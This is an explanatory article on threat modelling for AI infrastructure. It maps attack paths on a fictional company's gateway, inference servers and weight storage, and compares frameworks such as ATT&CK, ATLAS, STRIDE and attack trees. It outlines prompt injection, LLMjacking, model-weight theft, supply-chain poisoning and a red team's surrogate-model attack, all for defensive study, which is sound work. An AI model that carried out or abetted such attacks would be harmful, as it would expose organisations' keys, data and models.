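# Threat modelling for AI infrastructure: matching attack techniques to the systems that host AI models

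## The systems that host AI models and how to map them

Threat modelling is a computer security method for working out how someone could attack a system, and what its owners should do about it, before an attack happens. It produces a threat model, which is a written account of what the system contains, who might attack it and how, and how its owners respond. AI infrastructure is the hardware, software, accounts and networks that organisations use to store, serve and manage AI models, and most of it is ordinary IT. A company's chatbot may run on rented servers with graphics processors (GPUs), open-source software from a dozen projects and a handful of cloud accounts. Someone who takes over any of these can do a lot of harm without knowing any machine learning.

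Practitioners usually organise threat modelling around four questions, and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives their standard wording. The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the system. "What can go wrong?" leads to a list of attacks, and "What are we going to do about it?" to a list of defences. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", leads to tests and, later, to revisions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* softens it to "a good enough job", which is closer to how teams work, since no team lists every attack.

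The other questions depend on the first, because a company can't list the attacks on a server it doesn't know it owns. Course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison break the first question down into users, active components, data and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system with different privileges, such as where a stranger's request from the internet enters a company's network.

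Security teams describe attacks in a shared vocabulary. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining entry or stealing passwords, and a technique is a particular way of reaching it. For example, guessing passwords is one technique for stealing them, and reading them from a configuration file that a web server exposes to any visitor is another. An attack path is a sequence of techniques that leads from entry to a loss. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes catalogues of tactics and techniques, ATT&CK for ordinary IT and ATLAS for AI systems. Threat-informed defence means choosing and testing defences based on what attackers have done. A team starts with techniques used in real incidents, rather than a general list of good practice, and checks which of them would succeed on its own machines.

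### Attacks on the model and attacks on the machines

A person can attack an AI system through the model's inputs or through the machines that run it. Many academic papers study attacks through inputs. In the best-known example, researchers alter a photograph of a school bus with noise too faint for a person to notice, and an image classifier then labels the bus an ostrich. With a language model, the input is text, and the attacker looks for a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions. An attack on the machines doesn't require a specially crafted input. The attacker can copy the model weights (the numbers a model has learned, which are enough for someone else to run it), use the processors for other work, or edit the model file on the disk.

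Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, judge that attacking the server that hosts a model is often more practical than attacking the model through its inputs. Many published input attacks need gradients, which an outsider usually cannot calculate because they depend on the model's internals. An intruder on the server can use simpler means to slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or lower its accuracy. This comparison assumes that the intruder already has access, which is the hard part on a well-run network. Smith and Ingram survey known cases but do not measure how often attackers gain that access.

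The two kinds also overlap. Smith and Ingram describe a 2023 flaw in LangChain, a popular library for connecting language models to other software. A component meant for arithmetic ran the model's output directly as Python code, so a prompt could lead to a command being run on the host. A threat model of the infrastructure therefore has to record every place where a model's output can trigger another action, even if another team handles the prompts themselves.

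*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Tencent, divides the attack surface into infrastructure, tools and protocols, agent behaviour, and the model, and argues that each needs its own kind of evidence. A scanner can establish that a server is open to anyone by matching its reply against a known pattern, but no fixed pattern can settle whether someone can talk a model into misbehaving. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine goes further and argues that AI unsettles all four questions, because a language model's output varies from one run to the next and because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. That is fair for prompts but matters much less for infrastructure, where a storage folder that is open to anyone stays open until someone changes its settings.

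### The layers, from gateway to outside software

A user's request passes through several systems before an answer comes back, usually starting with an AI gateway, which passes requests from applications to models. Companies install a gateway so that many applications can share one address, one budget and one log. The gateway has to hold the keys to every model behind it, including paid accounts with outside providers, and it often keeps a record of prompts and answers. Whoever controls it can spend the company's money, read what users write and alter what they get back. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker could also work less directly, by putting malicious code in a widely used gateway library, where it would sit in the path of every request.

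If the company runs its own model, the gateway passes the request to an inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests. Common ones are Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) lists Ollama's functions, and chat is a small part of them. Ollama also reports its version, lists its models, shows their settings and prompt templates, fetches models from other servers, sends models to other servers, and creates, copies and deletes models. An attacker who can reach the server without a login can use its computing power for free, take the model and replace it.

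Many applications look up information before sending the user's question to the model. The company splits its documents into passages and stores them in a retrieval database (also called a "vector database") with embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. The application finds the passages nearest to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. The database thus holds a second copy of internal documents, often from several systems with their own access rules, and the copy does not always keep those rules. No Starch Press' *AI Threats*, a textbook chapter on securing AI systems, notes that embeddings can also leak sensitive information. An attacker who can write to the database can plant a passage that the model will treat as background.

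Workflow tools such as n8n, Dify and Langflow connect a model to other systems, such as mail, file storage, chat and customer databases, and store a credential for each one. Some also let users run code as a step in a workflow, so an attacker who gains access can run code on the host without exploiting a software flaw. Owners probably underrate the risk of this layer more than any other because it looks like office software, but an attacker who compromises it can gain access to every system it connects to.

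Most of these programs run in containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and runs it separately from other containers, although all containers on a machine normally share the core of one operating system. A scheduler, usually Kubernetes, assigns containers to machines, restarts those that fail and supplies passwords and keys as they start. An attacker who controls the scheduler can start a new container on any machine with any secret, which effectively gives them access to every program and secret, whereas an attacker in one container has access only to that program and its secrets.

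The GPU servers run the model's calculations, and while they do, their memory holds the complete weights and the prompts users just sent. The servers are expensive to rent, so their computing time alone is worth stealing. When a company rents them, the system also includes the provider's staff, management network and firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), and the company can inspect very little of these.

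Weight storage is usually a folder in a cloud storage service, from which the servers load the model when they start. A company cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The size of the weights gives little protection, since a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 140 GB, which can be copied in about 19 minutes over a steady connection of one gigabit per second. Someone who can write to the folder could instead change the model for every user at the next restart. Smith and Ingram cite published demonstrations of such tampering.

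Cloud identities connect the layers. They are the accounts, roles and keys under which people and programs act, and their only value is the permission they carry. An attacker with a key that is allowed to call an outside model doesn't need a server, and criminals now trade in such access. Using or reselling someone else's access to AI models without permission is called LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, a news report on the same findings, describes bills reaching $100,000 within minutes.

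All of these systems depend on outside software, including the libraries, container images, drivers and models that the company downloaded. This software runs with the privileges of whatever loads it. Late in 2022 an attacker published a package called torchtriton on Python's public package index, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a leading machine-learning library. Python's installer gave priority to the public copy, so the attacker didn't need an open port or a stolen password. Smith and Ingram report that the package collected user names, network addresses, environment variables (where programs often keep their keys) and files from the home directories of users who installed it.

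### What goes missing from the map

Businesses were struggling to keep track of their software even before employees began to build AI applications, according to the head of Censys, a company that scans the public internet, quoted in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026). Now a developer with a coding assistant can set up a new service in an afternoon. Censys uses the term "shadow AI" for the resulting tools that an organisation runs without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*).

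Censys found 164,088 internet addresses with exposed AI software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63% in nine months, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people host themselves, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Six days later Censys saw two of these panels on the open internet, and by 7 April it saw 85,478. A company that inventories its systems once a year could have missed this increase.

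n8n made up the largest share of the July count, with 113,926 hosts. Censys could read the version on 89% of them, and about three quarters of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases behind, which at n8n's pace is only about four months. These figures come from version numbers. Some of the flaws need particular settings before anyone can use them, and Censys itself cautions that exposure does not prove a server vulnerable, still less that someone has broken in.

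*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how a private Ollama test server usually becomes public. After installation, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Its local interface has no login, so making the port public exposes all its functions. The example in Ollama's own instructions for Docker, the widely used container software, makes the port public by default. An engineer who then blocks the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, may wrongly believe the server is protected, because Docker routes its traffic around ufw.

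The security company Rapid7 scanned for such servers on 10 November 2026. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%) showed signs that strangers had accessed them. The signs were in the list of models that each server shows to any visitor. On 3,091 servers, the list included names that look like markers left by automated probes, and on 55 it included encoded paths to files such as the system's password file. The paths show which files someone was trying to get but do not prove that anyone got them. Some of the markers dated from June, so for five months either no one had looked at the model list or no one had understood it.

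Keys are harder to find than servers because a key has no address to scan. Engineers paste keys into notebooks, scripts and environment variables, and the keys keep working after the project ends. A server's login to a cloud account can also serve as a key. Of the open Ollama servers, 79% listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to an Ollama account, strangers could use that account through the open port. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it could not tell how many of the servers were signed in.

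Published totals for exposed services vary widely, mostly because the researchers counted different things. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) is the broadest early survey. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, followed Ollama servers for 293 days. Elzer and colleagues cite Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and a total from Xu and colleagues, who followed Ollama servers for 362 days. For *Ollama Drama* (2025), Censys also sent each server two harmless questions to see whether the model would reply.

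| Count | When | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* | published May 2025 | public services, 15 model-serving frameworks | 320,102 |
| Censys | September 2025 | public Ollama hosts | 10,600, of which 1,500 replied |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | all Ollama hosts seen in the period | 175,000, with a persistent core of 23,000 |
| Xu and colleagues, in Elzer and colleagues | 362 days | all Ollama endpoints seen in the period | 152,137 |
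| Shodan, in Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | public Ollama instances | nearly 20,000 |
| Censys, in Pogorelec | July 2026 | addresses running any of 44 AI products | 267,915 |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | open Ollama servers | 7,675 |

The two large Ollama figures are cumulative. They include servers that were up for a day, and a server whose provider changes its address can appear more than once. The single scans suggest that about 8,000 to 20,000 Ollama servers are open at any one time, and that many more are open at some point during a year. That range is uncertain because the scanners use different methods and some of the servers they find are honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks). Elzer and colleagues, for example, ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama servers in the summer of 2026. The drop from 320,102 to 267,915 also doesn't show a decline, because the first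 number counts services, the second counts addresses, and the two cover different lists of products.

The surveys agree more closely that logins are often missing. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 survey, reports widespread unauthenticated access to critical operations. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, cites a VPN vendor's count in which only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login at the web level. The vendor has a commercial interest, and a web login is only one way to protect a service, but the count is consistent with the survey's finding. Thousands of owners have already given attackers the access that Smith and Ingram say an attacker must first have.

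### Mapping Company R

Company R, the worked example throughout, is invented. It sells a contract-review service to law firms. Its main product is a 140 GB model with 70 billion parameters, which it has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own material. For some requests, it calls two outside providers' models through a gateway. It owns no data centre and rents 16 GPU servers.

The No Starch Press chapter gives the usual order of work as identifying the system's boundaries, then its assets, its data flows, and finally the threats. For infrastructure that has grown without a plan, it is better to start with a simple inventory and draw the trust boundaries once the data flows are known.

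The first step is therefore an inventory, which should draw on records that different people keep for different purposes. Company R's scheduler lists 15 GPU servers, but the landlord's invoice lists 16, because an engineer rented one in the spring to try out a compressed version of the model under Ollama. Cloud bills, domain records, code repositories and the sign-in logs of outside providers also turn up things that other records miss, as do checks from outside the network. Cornelißen advises testing from another network, such as a phone's hotspot, and checking alternative ports, IPv6 addresses, proxies and tunnels, because one unanswered request proves little. Scanning products are of limited help. Yang and colleagues found that the mainstream databases for recognising software largely lack entries for AI components, and that these components' version numbers follow no common pattern (llama.cpp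 just counts its builds), which makes them hard for tools to compare. The inventory should give the exact build of each component, as part of an AI bill of materials.

Assets come second. An asset is anything of value that needs protection. Company R's assets are the weights, its customers' contracts, its accounts with the two providers, the GPU time and the correctness of the answers. Each asset needs a list of the places where it exists. The inventory shows one model file in cloud storage, but twelve servers also load the full model to answer requests and three more load it for fine-tuning, which makes sixteen full copies. The test server holds another copy at a quarter of the size (35 GB, at half a byte per parameter), so restricting access to the storage folder protects only one of seventeen copies.

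| Part | What it holds | What can reach it | What its loss would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | keys to two outside providers; 30 days of prompts | customers' software, over the internet | large bills; contract text in strangers' hands |
| Inference servers (on 12 GPU servers) | full weights and current prompts | the gateway; the scheduler | theft or replacement of the model; no service |
| Retrieval database | passages from customers' contracts | the contract-review application; the workflow tool | disclosure of contracts; planted passages |
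| Workflow tool | credentials for mail, file storage and the customer database | all staff | entry to each of those systems |
| Containers and scheduler | passwords and keys for every service | four engineers; the build system | control of 15 GPU servers |
| GPU servers (16, rented) | weights on disk and in memory | engineers; the landlord's staff | stolen computing time; stolen weights |
| Weight storage | the 140 GB model and earlier versions | GPU servers; fine-tuning jobs | permanent loss of secrecy; tampering |
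| Cloud identities | permission to use all of the above | staff, programs, anyone with a copied key | depends on the key; at worst, everything |
| Outside software | the base model, libraries, images, drivers | public registries, at every build | hostile code with the privileges of its host |

The third thing to map is how data flows between the systems. A customer's request reaches the gateway, which checks the customer's key. The contract-review application adds passages from the retrieval database, and the gateway sends the finished prompt either to Company R's own model or to an outside provider. Everyone at the company can draw this flow from memory, but the slower ones are easier to forget. The servers load weights from storage at each restart. The build system downloads libraries and container images from public registries whenever it runs. Every night, the workflow tool copies new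 contracts from file storage into the retrieval database. The gateway also logs prompts and keeps them for a month.

Trust boundaries are the points where a flow passes between different levels of privilege. For a model behind an interface, the No Starch Press chapter assigns low trust to the user's side, medium trust to the interface layer, and high trust to databases and models. At Company R, this scheme would put the workflow tool, which every employee can open, in the same high-trust zone as the model weights, so the company is better off with a boundary around each part that holds keys to other parts. A second diagram in the chapter separates the experimental environment from production. Company R's separation is faulty because the engineer who set up the test server gave it a storage key to fetch the model, and that key, since forgotten, also opens the production folder. Other boundaries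 run between Company R and its landlord, between the company and its outside providers, and between the public registries and the build system.

The last step is to write down the assumptions, which are whatever the map takes for granted. Teams tend to skip this, perhaps because the statements look too obvious to need writing. Each should be specific enough for someone to check it, and each should have a name beside it. Company R's first list reads:

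- The inference servers accept connections from the gateway and from nowhere else.
- The host firewall blocks every port that the engineers have not opened on purpose.
- Only the GPU servers and the fine-tuning jobs can read the weight storage.
- The landlord erases the disks before another customer gets the machine.
- The outside providers do not keep Company R's prompts.

Company R can test the first three assumptions itself. For the other two it relies on contracts and its suppliers' assurances, so the map should mark them as unverified. The second assumption failed on the first afternoon. An engineer connected through a phone hotspot requested the model list from the sixteenth server and received it, although the machine's firewall had a rule to block such requests. Ollama was running there in a Docker container, and the list included two models that nobody at Company R had installed.

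## Choosing a framework for describing attacks

Company R's map shows what the company owns, but not how someone would attack it. To work that out, security teams use methods and catalogues. A method is a procedure for finding threats in a particular system, and the best known are STRIDE, attack trees and PASTA. A catalogue lists attacks or weaknesses that other people have already found and named. Examples include ATT&CK, ATLAS, the lists from OWASP (a software security non-profit) and the taxonomy from NIST (the American standards institute). MAESTRO, a newer framework for AI agents, has elements of both.

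Catalogues and methods work better together, though both are called "frameworks" and teams often choose one over the other. A team that uses only a catalogue will probably miss faults specific to its own design. It may find those faults with a method, but if it has no catalogue and describes them in its own words, it can't look up who has used such an attack before or how other companies detect it.

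Theft of the keys held by Company R's gateway is a good test case because it uses ordinary IT techniques to gain access to AI models. The gateway reads its keys, one for each outside provider, from a configuration file when it starts. An attacker on the internet who finds a flaw in the gateway can read the file, take the keys and sell access to the models, and the providers will bill Company R for the usage.

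### ATT&CK

ATT&CK is "grounded in real-world observations" of what intruders do (MITRE, 2026). Its main part, Enterprise, is a matrix with a column for each tactic and the techniques listed underneath. Two smaller matrices cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques, so phishing by attachment and phishing by link have separate entries. A technique can also serve several goals. Valid Accounts, the use of a genuine login by someone who shouldn't have it, appears in four columns because it can help an attacker get in, stay in, gain more privileges and avoid notice.

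The columns run roughly in the order of an intrusion, but Rees warns students in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* not to read them as a timeline. Attackers skip columns and go back to earlier ones. A team that wants the order of events has to add it. *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes a tool for this called Attack Flow, which joins techniques into sequences.

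A company needs only the part of the matrix that covers its own systems. Each technique lists the platforms it works on, such as Windows, Linux, containers, network devices, rented cloud servers, software that a supplier hosts, and identity providers (the services that handle logins). In October 2024, MITRE replaced platforms named after products, including Office 365 and Google Workspace, with general categories, according to its *Updates* (2024). Company R can select Linux, containers, cloud servers, hosted software and identity providers, and add Windows if its engineers' laptops run it. The matrix has no platform for GPUs or models, so a GPU server has to be listed as a Linux machine, which works for most attacks on it but not for the few that depend on the processor itself.

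The advice on detection is often the most useful part of a technique's entry for a defender. MITRE has replaced its old detection notes with "detection strategies" and "analytics" (*Updates*, 2025). A detection strategy describes the behaviour that reveals a technique. An analytic turns the strategy into a check on one platform and lists the logs that the check needs. For Company R's gateway, the strategy might be to look for any program other than the gateway opening the configuration file, and the Linux analytic would need a log of file access. If the gateway's host doesn't keep such a log, the team finds out before an attack that it can't run the check.

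MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. The Enterprise matrix now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It also has 1,770 analytics and 703 detection strategies, almost as many strategies as techniques and sub-techniques combined. The release also adds a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems.

Two of the new techniques are direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker either gives the model instructions directly or hides them in material it will read later. MITRE put both under Execution, the tactic of running code on the victim's systems. That makes sense for a model with tools, since a sentence can then have the same effect as a command, as in the LangChain flaw of 2023. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report on the release, also lists data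 theft through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which attackers use to get around a second login step.

The theft of Company R's keys becomes a chain of four techniques in ATT&CK:

1. Exploit Public-Facing Application, when the attacker uses the flaw in the gateway.
2. Unsecured Credentials, when the attacker reads the keys from the file.
3. Valid Accounts, when the attacker presents the keys to the providers.
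4. Resource Hijacking, when strangers use the models at Company R's expense.

Writing the attack as a chain of steps shows Company R where it could notice the theft. The first two steps happen on its own machine and leave traces in its logs. The last two happen at the providers, where the company can see only what they choose to show, perhaps a daily spending total. The chain doesn't show why the company could lose both keys through a single flaw.

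### ATLAS

In 2020 Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, targeted an internal model that automatically assigned cloud resources. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, describes how the team did this without touching the code. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and fed those to the original, which approved requests it should have refused. ATT&CK had no names for these steps. That October, MITRE, Microsoft and others created a catalogue that named them, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021.

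ATLAS lists techniques under columns of tactics, as ATT&CK does, so anyone who can read ATT&CK can read ATLAS. Of its 16 tactics, 14 come from ATT&CK and two are specific to ATLAS. AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker gets to use a model, from sending queries like any customer to having the weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a copy of the model to practise on or planting a backdoor in it. ATLAS gives the ATT&CK identifier for each shared tactic, so a team can describe the break-in with ATT&CK and the attack on the model with ATLAS. The shared tactics have matched less closely since April 2026, when MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The ATLAS release of late May still had the single tactic.

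ATLAS also accepts a kind of evidence that ATT&CK does not. MITRE (2023) bases it on observed attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Some of the cases are costly crimes, including an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million. Others, like Microsoft's, are exercises. For several years a reader had to open the case studies to find out which was which. Since September 2025 every technique has carried a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as follows:

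- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

This level may be the most practical feature of ATLAS for a company with little time, because the company can use it to set aside techniques that exist only in papers. But the level records only whether a technique has been used anywhere, even once, not how often it is used or whether it is used against companies like Company R.

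The catalogue has grown quickly. The first row below comes from MITRE (2021) and the second from the September 2025 notes. The third combines CyberDefenders' figures with those of EC-Council, a certification body.

| ATLAS release | Tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 47 | not given | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 112 | 26 | 33 |
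| 27 May 2026 | 16 | about 170 | 35 | 57 |

ATLAS gained nearly as many entries in the last eight months of that period as in the four years before. Much of this growth came from Secure AI, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), the project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. It also built the filter that sorts the matrix by maturity and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. Sixteen companies contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and five banks.

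Many of the newer entries concern AI agents. MITRE and Zenity wrote the 15 techniques and sub-techniques from September 2025 together. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has an interest in this part of the catalogue growing, but the entries are still useful. Zenity counts the credentials that agents rely on among attackers' new targets, and two of the September techniques describe ways to steal them. An attacker can read them from an agent's configuration or use a model to search a retrieval database for passwords written in documents.

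For the theft at Company R, ATLAS has an Unsecured Credentials technique like ATT&CK's, an AI Model Access tactic for what the thief does next, and a case study of LLMjacking. It adds little to the ATT&CK chain for the break-in, but the team can use it to find places they might not have checked, such as the workflow tool's settings and the retrieval database. If an engineer has ever saved a provider key in the same file storage as the contracts, the nightly copying may have put the key in the database too, where a well-chosen question could retrieve it.

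### Methods that start from the design

Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised STRIDE in 1999. The name is a list of six things that can go wrong:

- **Spoofing:** someone pretends to be another person or program.
- **Tampering:** someone alters data or code.
- **Repudiation:** someone can deny an action because no record proves it.
- **Information disclosure:** someone reads what they shouldn't.
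- **Denial of service:** someone stops the system from working.
- **Elevation of privilege:** someone gains rights that nobody granted them.

To apply STRIDE, a team goes through its data-flow diagram one element at a time. For a running program, it considers all six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For a data store or a flow between two programs, it usually considers only tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The method requires a diagram and people who know the system, but no knowledge of past attacks.

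Considering information disclosure at the gateway leads a team straight to the configuration file. Considering repudiation reveals a less obvious fault. All of Company R's customers share one key per provider, so the provider's records show a single caller. After a theft, Company R could not tell the thief's requests from its customers', and it could not dispute the bill. The providers also accept the key from any address on the internet, a related fault that the team would find by considering spoofing. A team can find these design faults even if nobody has exploited them before, but it could read all 227 techniques in ATT&CK without coming across them in this form.

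An attack tree starts from the loss and works backwards. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised the technique, also in 1999. The team puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then keeps dividing these until each item is small enough to judge. An OR node needs only one of its branches to succeed, while an AND node needs all of them. If the team estimates the attacker's effort for each item at the bottom, it can work out the effort for the goal. The effort for an OR node is that of the branch requiring the least effort, and the effort for an AND node is the sum across its branches.

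Company R's engineers put "use our provider keys" at the top and guess at the effort in days. Finding and using a flaw in the gateway takes 10 days. Getting into the scheduler, which supplies the gateway with its secrets, takes an engineer's password (4 days) and a way past the second login step (8 days), so 12 in all. Slipping malicious code into a library that the gateway uses takes 60. Then someone remembers that the keys are also in a notebook in a shared code repository, where an outsider with one contractor's login could find them in a day. The effort for the whole tree is

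min(10, 4 + 8, 60, 1) = 1 day.

If the company spends a month hardening the gateway and triples the effort needed to attack it to 30 days, the result is still 1. If it deletes the notebook and has the providers issue new keys, the result rises to 10 in a morning. The numbers are guesses, but the one for the notebook would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change the order of work. The result can still mislead if the tree is missing a branch. Before somebody remembered the notebook, the engineers would have done the same arithmetic and started with the gateway.

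PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, takes the most work of the methods. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana designed it in seven stages. The team sets out the business objectives, defines the technical scope, breaks the application into parts, analyses the threats, looks for weaknesses, models the attacks, and works out the risk and its effect on the business. STRIDE and attack trees can be used as tools within it. In the gateway case, PASTA would begin with Company R's business, which depends on discretion. Law firms would forgive Company R for having to pay a large bill, but probably not for exposing a client's contract. The team would therefore shift its attention from the keys to the 30 days of prompts in the gateway's log, which the same flaw would expose. The method needs managers and developers as well as security staff, and a full pass can take weeks.

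Ken Huang published MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in February 2025. It divides an AI system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding market of agents and users. MAESTRO lists typical threats for each layer, and the team then looks for attacks that cross between layers. This approach suits the gateway's keys, because an attacker could get in through the workflow tool in the agent frameworks layer, reach the gateway in the infrastructure layer and then use a provider's foundation model. Much of MAESTRO would not apply to a company without agents, and a gateway that also handles logging and access control fits into three layers at once.

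### The OWASP lists and the NIST taxonomy

OWASP publishes short lists of the most serious risks in a field, ranked by groups of volunteers. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models has ten entries, from prompt injection to unbounded consumption, each with a description, examples and advice on prevention. Developers can read it in an hour. The list has no good entry for the theft at Company R. Unbounded consumption covers the bill, and supply chain would cover a malicious library, but a web service that exposes its configuration file is an old problem that OWASP's older list for web applications covers better. OWASP now also has separate lists for AI agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools.

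*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's scholarly taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides attacks on generative models into five groups: attacks that make the system unavailable, corrupt its results, breach privacy, misuse the model, or come through the supply chain. Each attack has a number, so a report can refer to it exactly. The paper notes that an attack's power may also depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure, but it does not classify infrastructure. The nearest entry to Company R's problem is "Compromising connected resources", one of the privacy attacks.

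NIST (2026) released a public draft of a new edition on 9 November and will take comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents and adds a separate index for them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", so a search for "AI" may find nothing. Because agents hold credentials and act on other systems, this edition should be more relevant to infrastructure than the last. The text may still change, so a company would be unwise to base its records on the draft's numbering before the final version appears.

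| Framework | What the team puts in | What it gets out | What it would miss about the gateway's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK | its platforms and a suspected attack | named techniques, with detections and known users | the shared key, a fault of design |
| ATLAS | its AI systems and who can reach them | named techniques, with maturity and case studies | most of the detail of the break-in |
| STRIDE | a data-flow diagram | threats to each part of the diagram | whether anyone carries out such attacks |
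| Attack tree | one loss and the ways to cause it | the easiest path and what would block it | every other loss, such as the logged prompts |
| PASTA | business aims, design, known weaknesses | risks ranked by their effect on the business | little, if the team finishes |
| MAESTRO | an agent system in seven layers | threats in each layer and between layers | ways to detect the theft |
| OWASP lists | an application and its developers' time | a check against ten common risks | the configuration file |
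| NIST taxonomy | a known attack on a model | an exact label and possible mitigations | nearly all of it |

### Objections to the catalogues

A technique enters ATT&CK only after somebody has suffered from it, noticed and published a report, so a company that defends only against the list is always a little late. Critics of catalogues object to this delay, but it seems less serious than the pace of change in AI might suggest, because attackers appear to be mostly using old techniques faster. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a review of research from around the Black Hat security conference in August, found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods that defenders already face.

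The delay is also getting shorter. On 9 February, five weeks after OpenClaw first shipped with a control panel, Sundar (2026), of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, wrote about an ATLAS investigation of the agent. Most of the 85,000 panels that Censys found in April were probably not yet online. ATLAS is also forward-looking to some extent, because it includes techniques at the Feasible level, which by definition have worked only in research.

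Speed is harder to describe in ATT&CK because the matrix has no column for time. An AI agent that goes from entry to theft in 20 minutes and a person who takes three weeks produce the same list of techniques, but a company that reads its alerts every morning would catch only the person. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, mapped a year of AI-assisted attacks onto ATT&CK for Anthropic and found patterns that challenge the usual assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques are more dangerous. A team can still use ATT&CK for such attacks, but it should also record how long each step would take.

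A complaint more specific to AI infrastructure is that ATLAS leans towards attacks on the model itself. This is deliberate, since its two original tactics cover what ATT&CK left out. Despite its name, ATLAS is not a complete catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Most of what Company R owns is ordinary IT, and ATT&CK's coverage of ordinary IT has been improving. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* notes that version 18 added or deepened coverage of Kubernetes, build pipelines and cloud databases. For the systems in Company R's inventory, ATT&CK should therefore come first and ATLAS second. The two frameworks also overlap more than they used to, because prompt injection now has entries in both.

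Critics are right that ATT&CK describes behaviour more than design flaws. An entry for stolen credentials covers what thieves do with a key and how to spot them, but not whether the key gave access to too much in the first place. ATT&CK's 44 Enterprise mitigations help a little, but they are general advice and not specific to Company R's gateway. The remedy is to use a threat modelling method as well. Applying STRIDE to the diagram alone was enough to find the shared key.

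Another difficulty is that the lists overlap. *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a chapter of an online guide to OWASP's AI lists, matches that one attack to five entries across three of them: prompt injection, embedding weaknesses, agent goal hijacking, tool poisoning and context spoofing. The lists also group attacks differently. WitnessAI, a security vendor, points out that OWASP treats jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS lists it as a separate technique. Two teams could therefore find the same problem in the same system and report different totals.

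The lists are still useful because they serve different readers, and even an imperfect shared vocabulary is better than none. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that without one, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". However, it puts ATLAS in its "Assess" category, for things worth exploring, which is weaker than recommending that every client adopt it. The duplication creates the most work when a team tries to keep every list up to date. It creates very little if the team records each threat once, under one identifier, and looks up the others only when a customer or an auditor asks for them.

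### Combinations for different teams

The right combination of frameworks depends on a team's size and what it stands to lose. The suggestions here are judgements based on each framework's inputs and outputs, and no trial has ranked the combinations on AI infrastructure.

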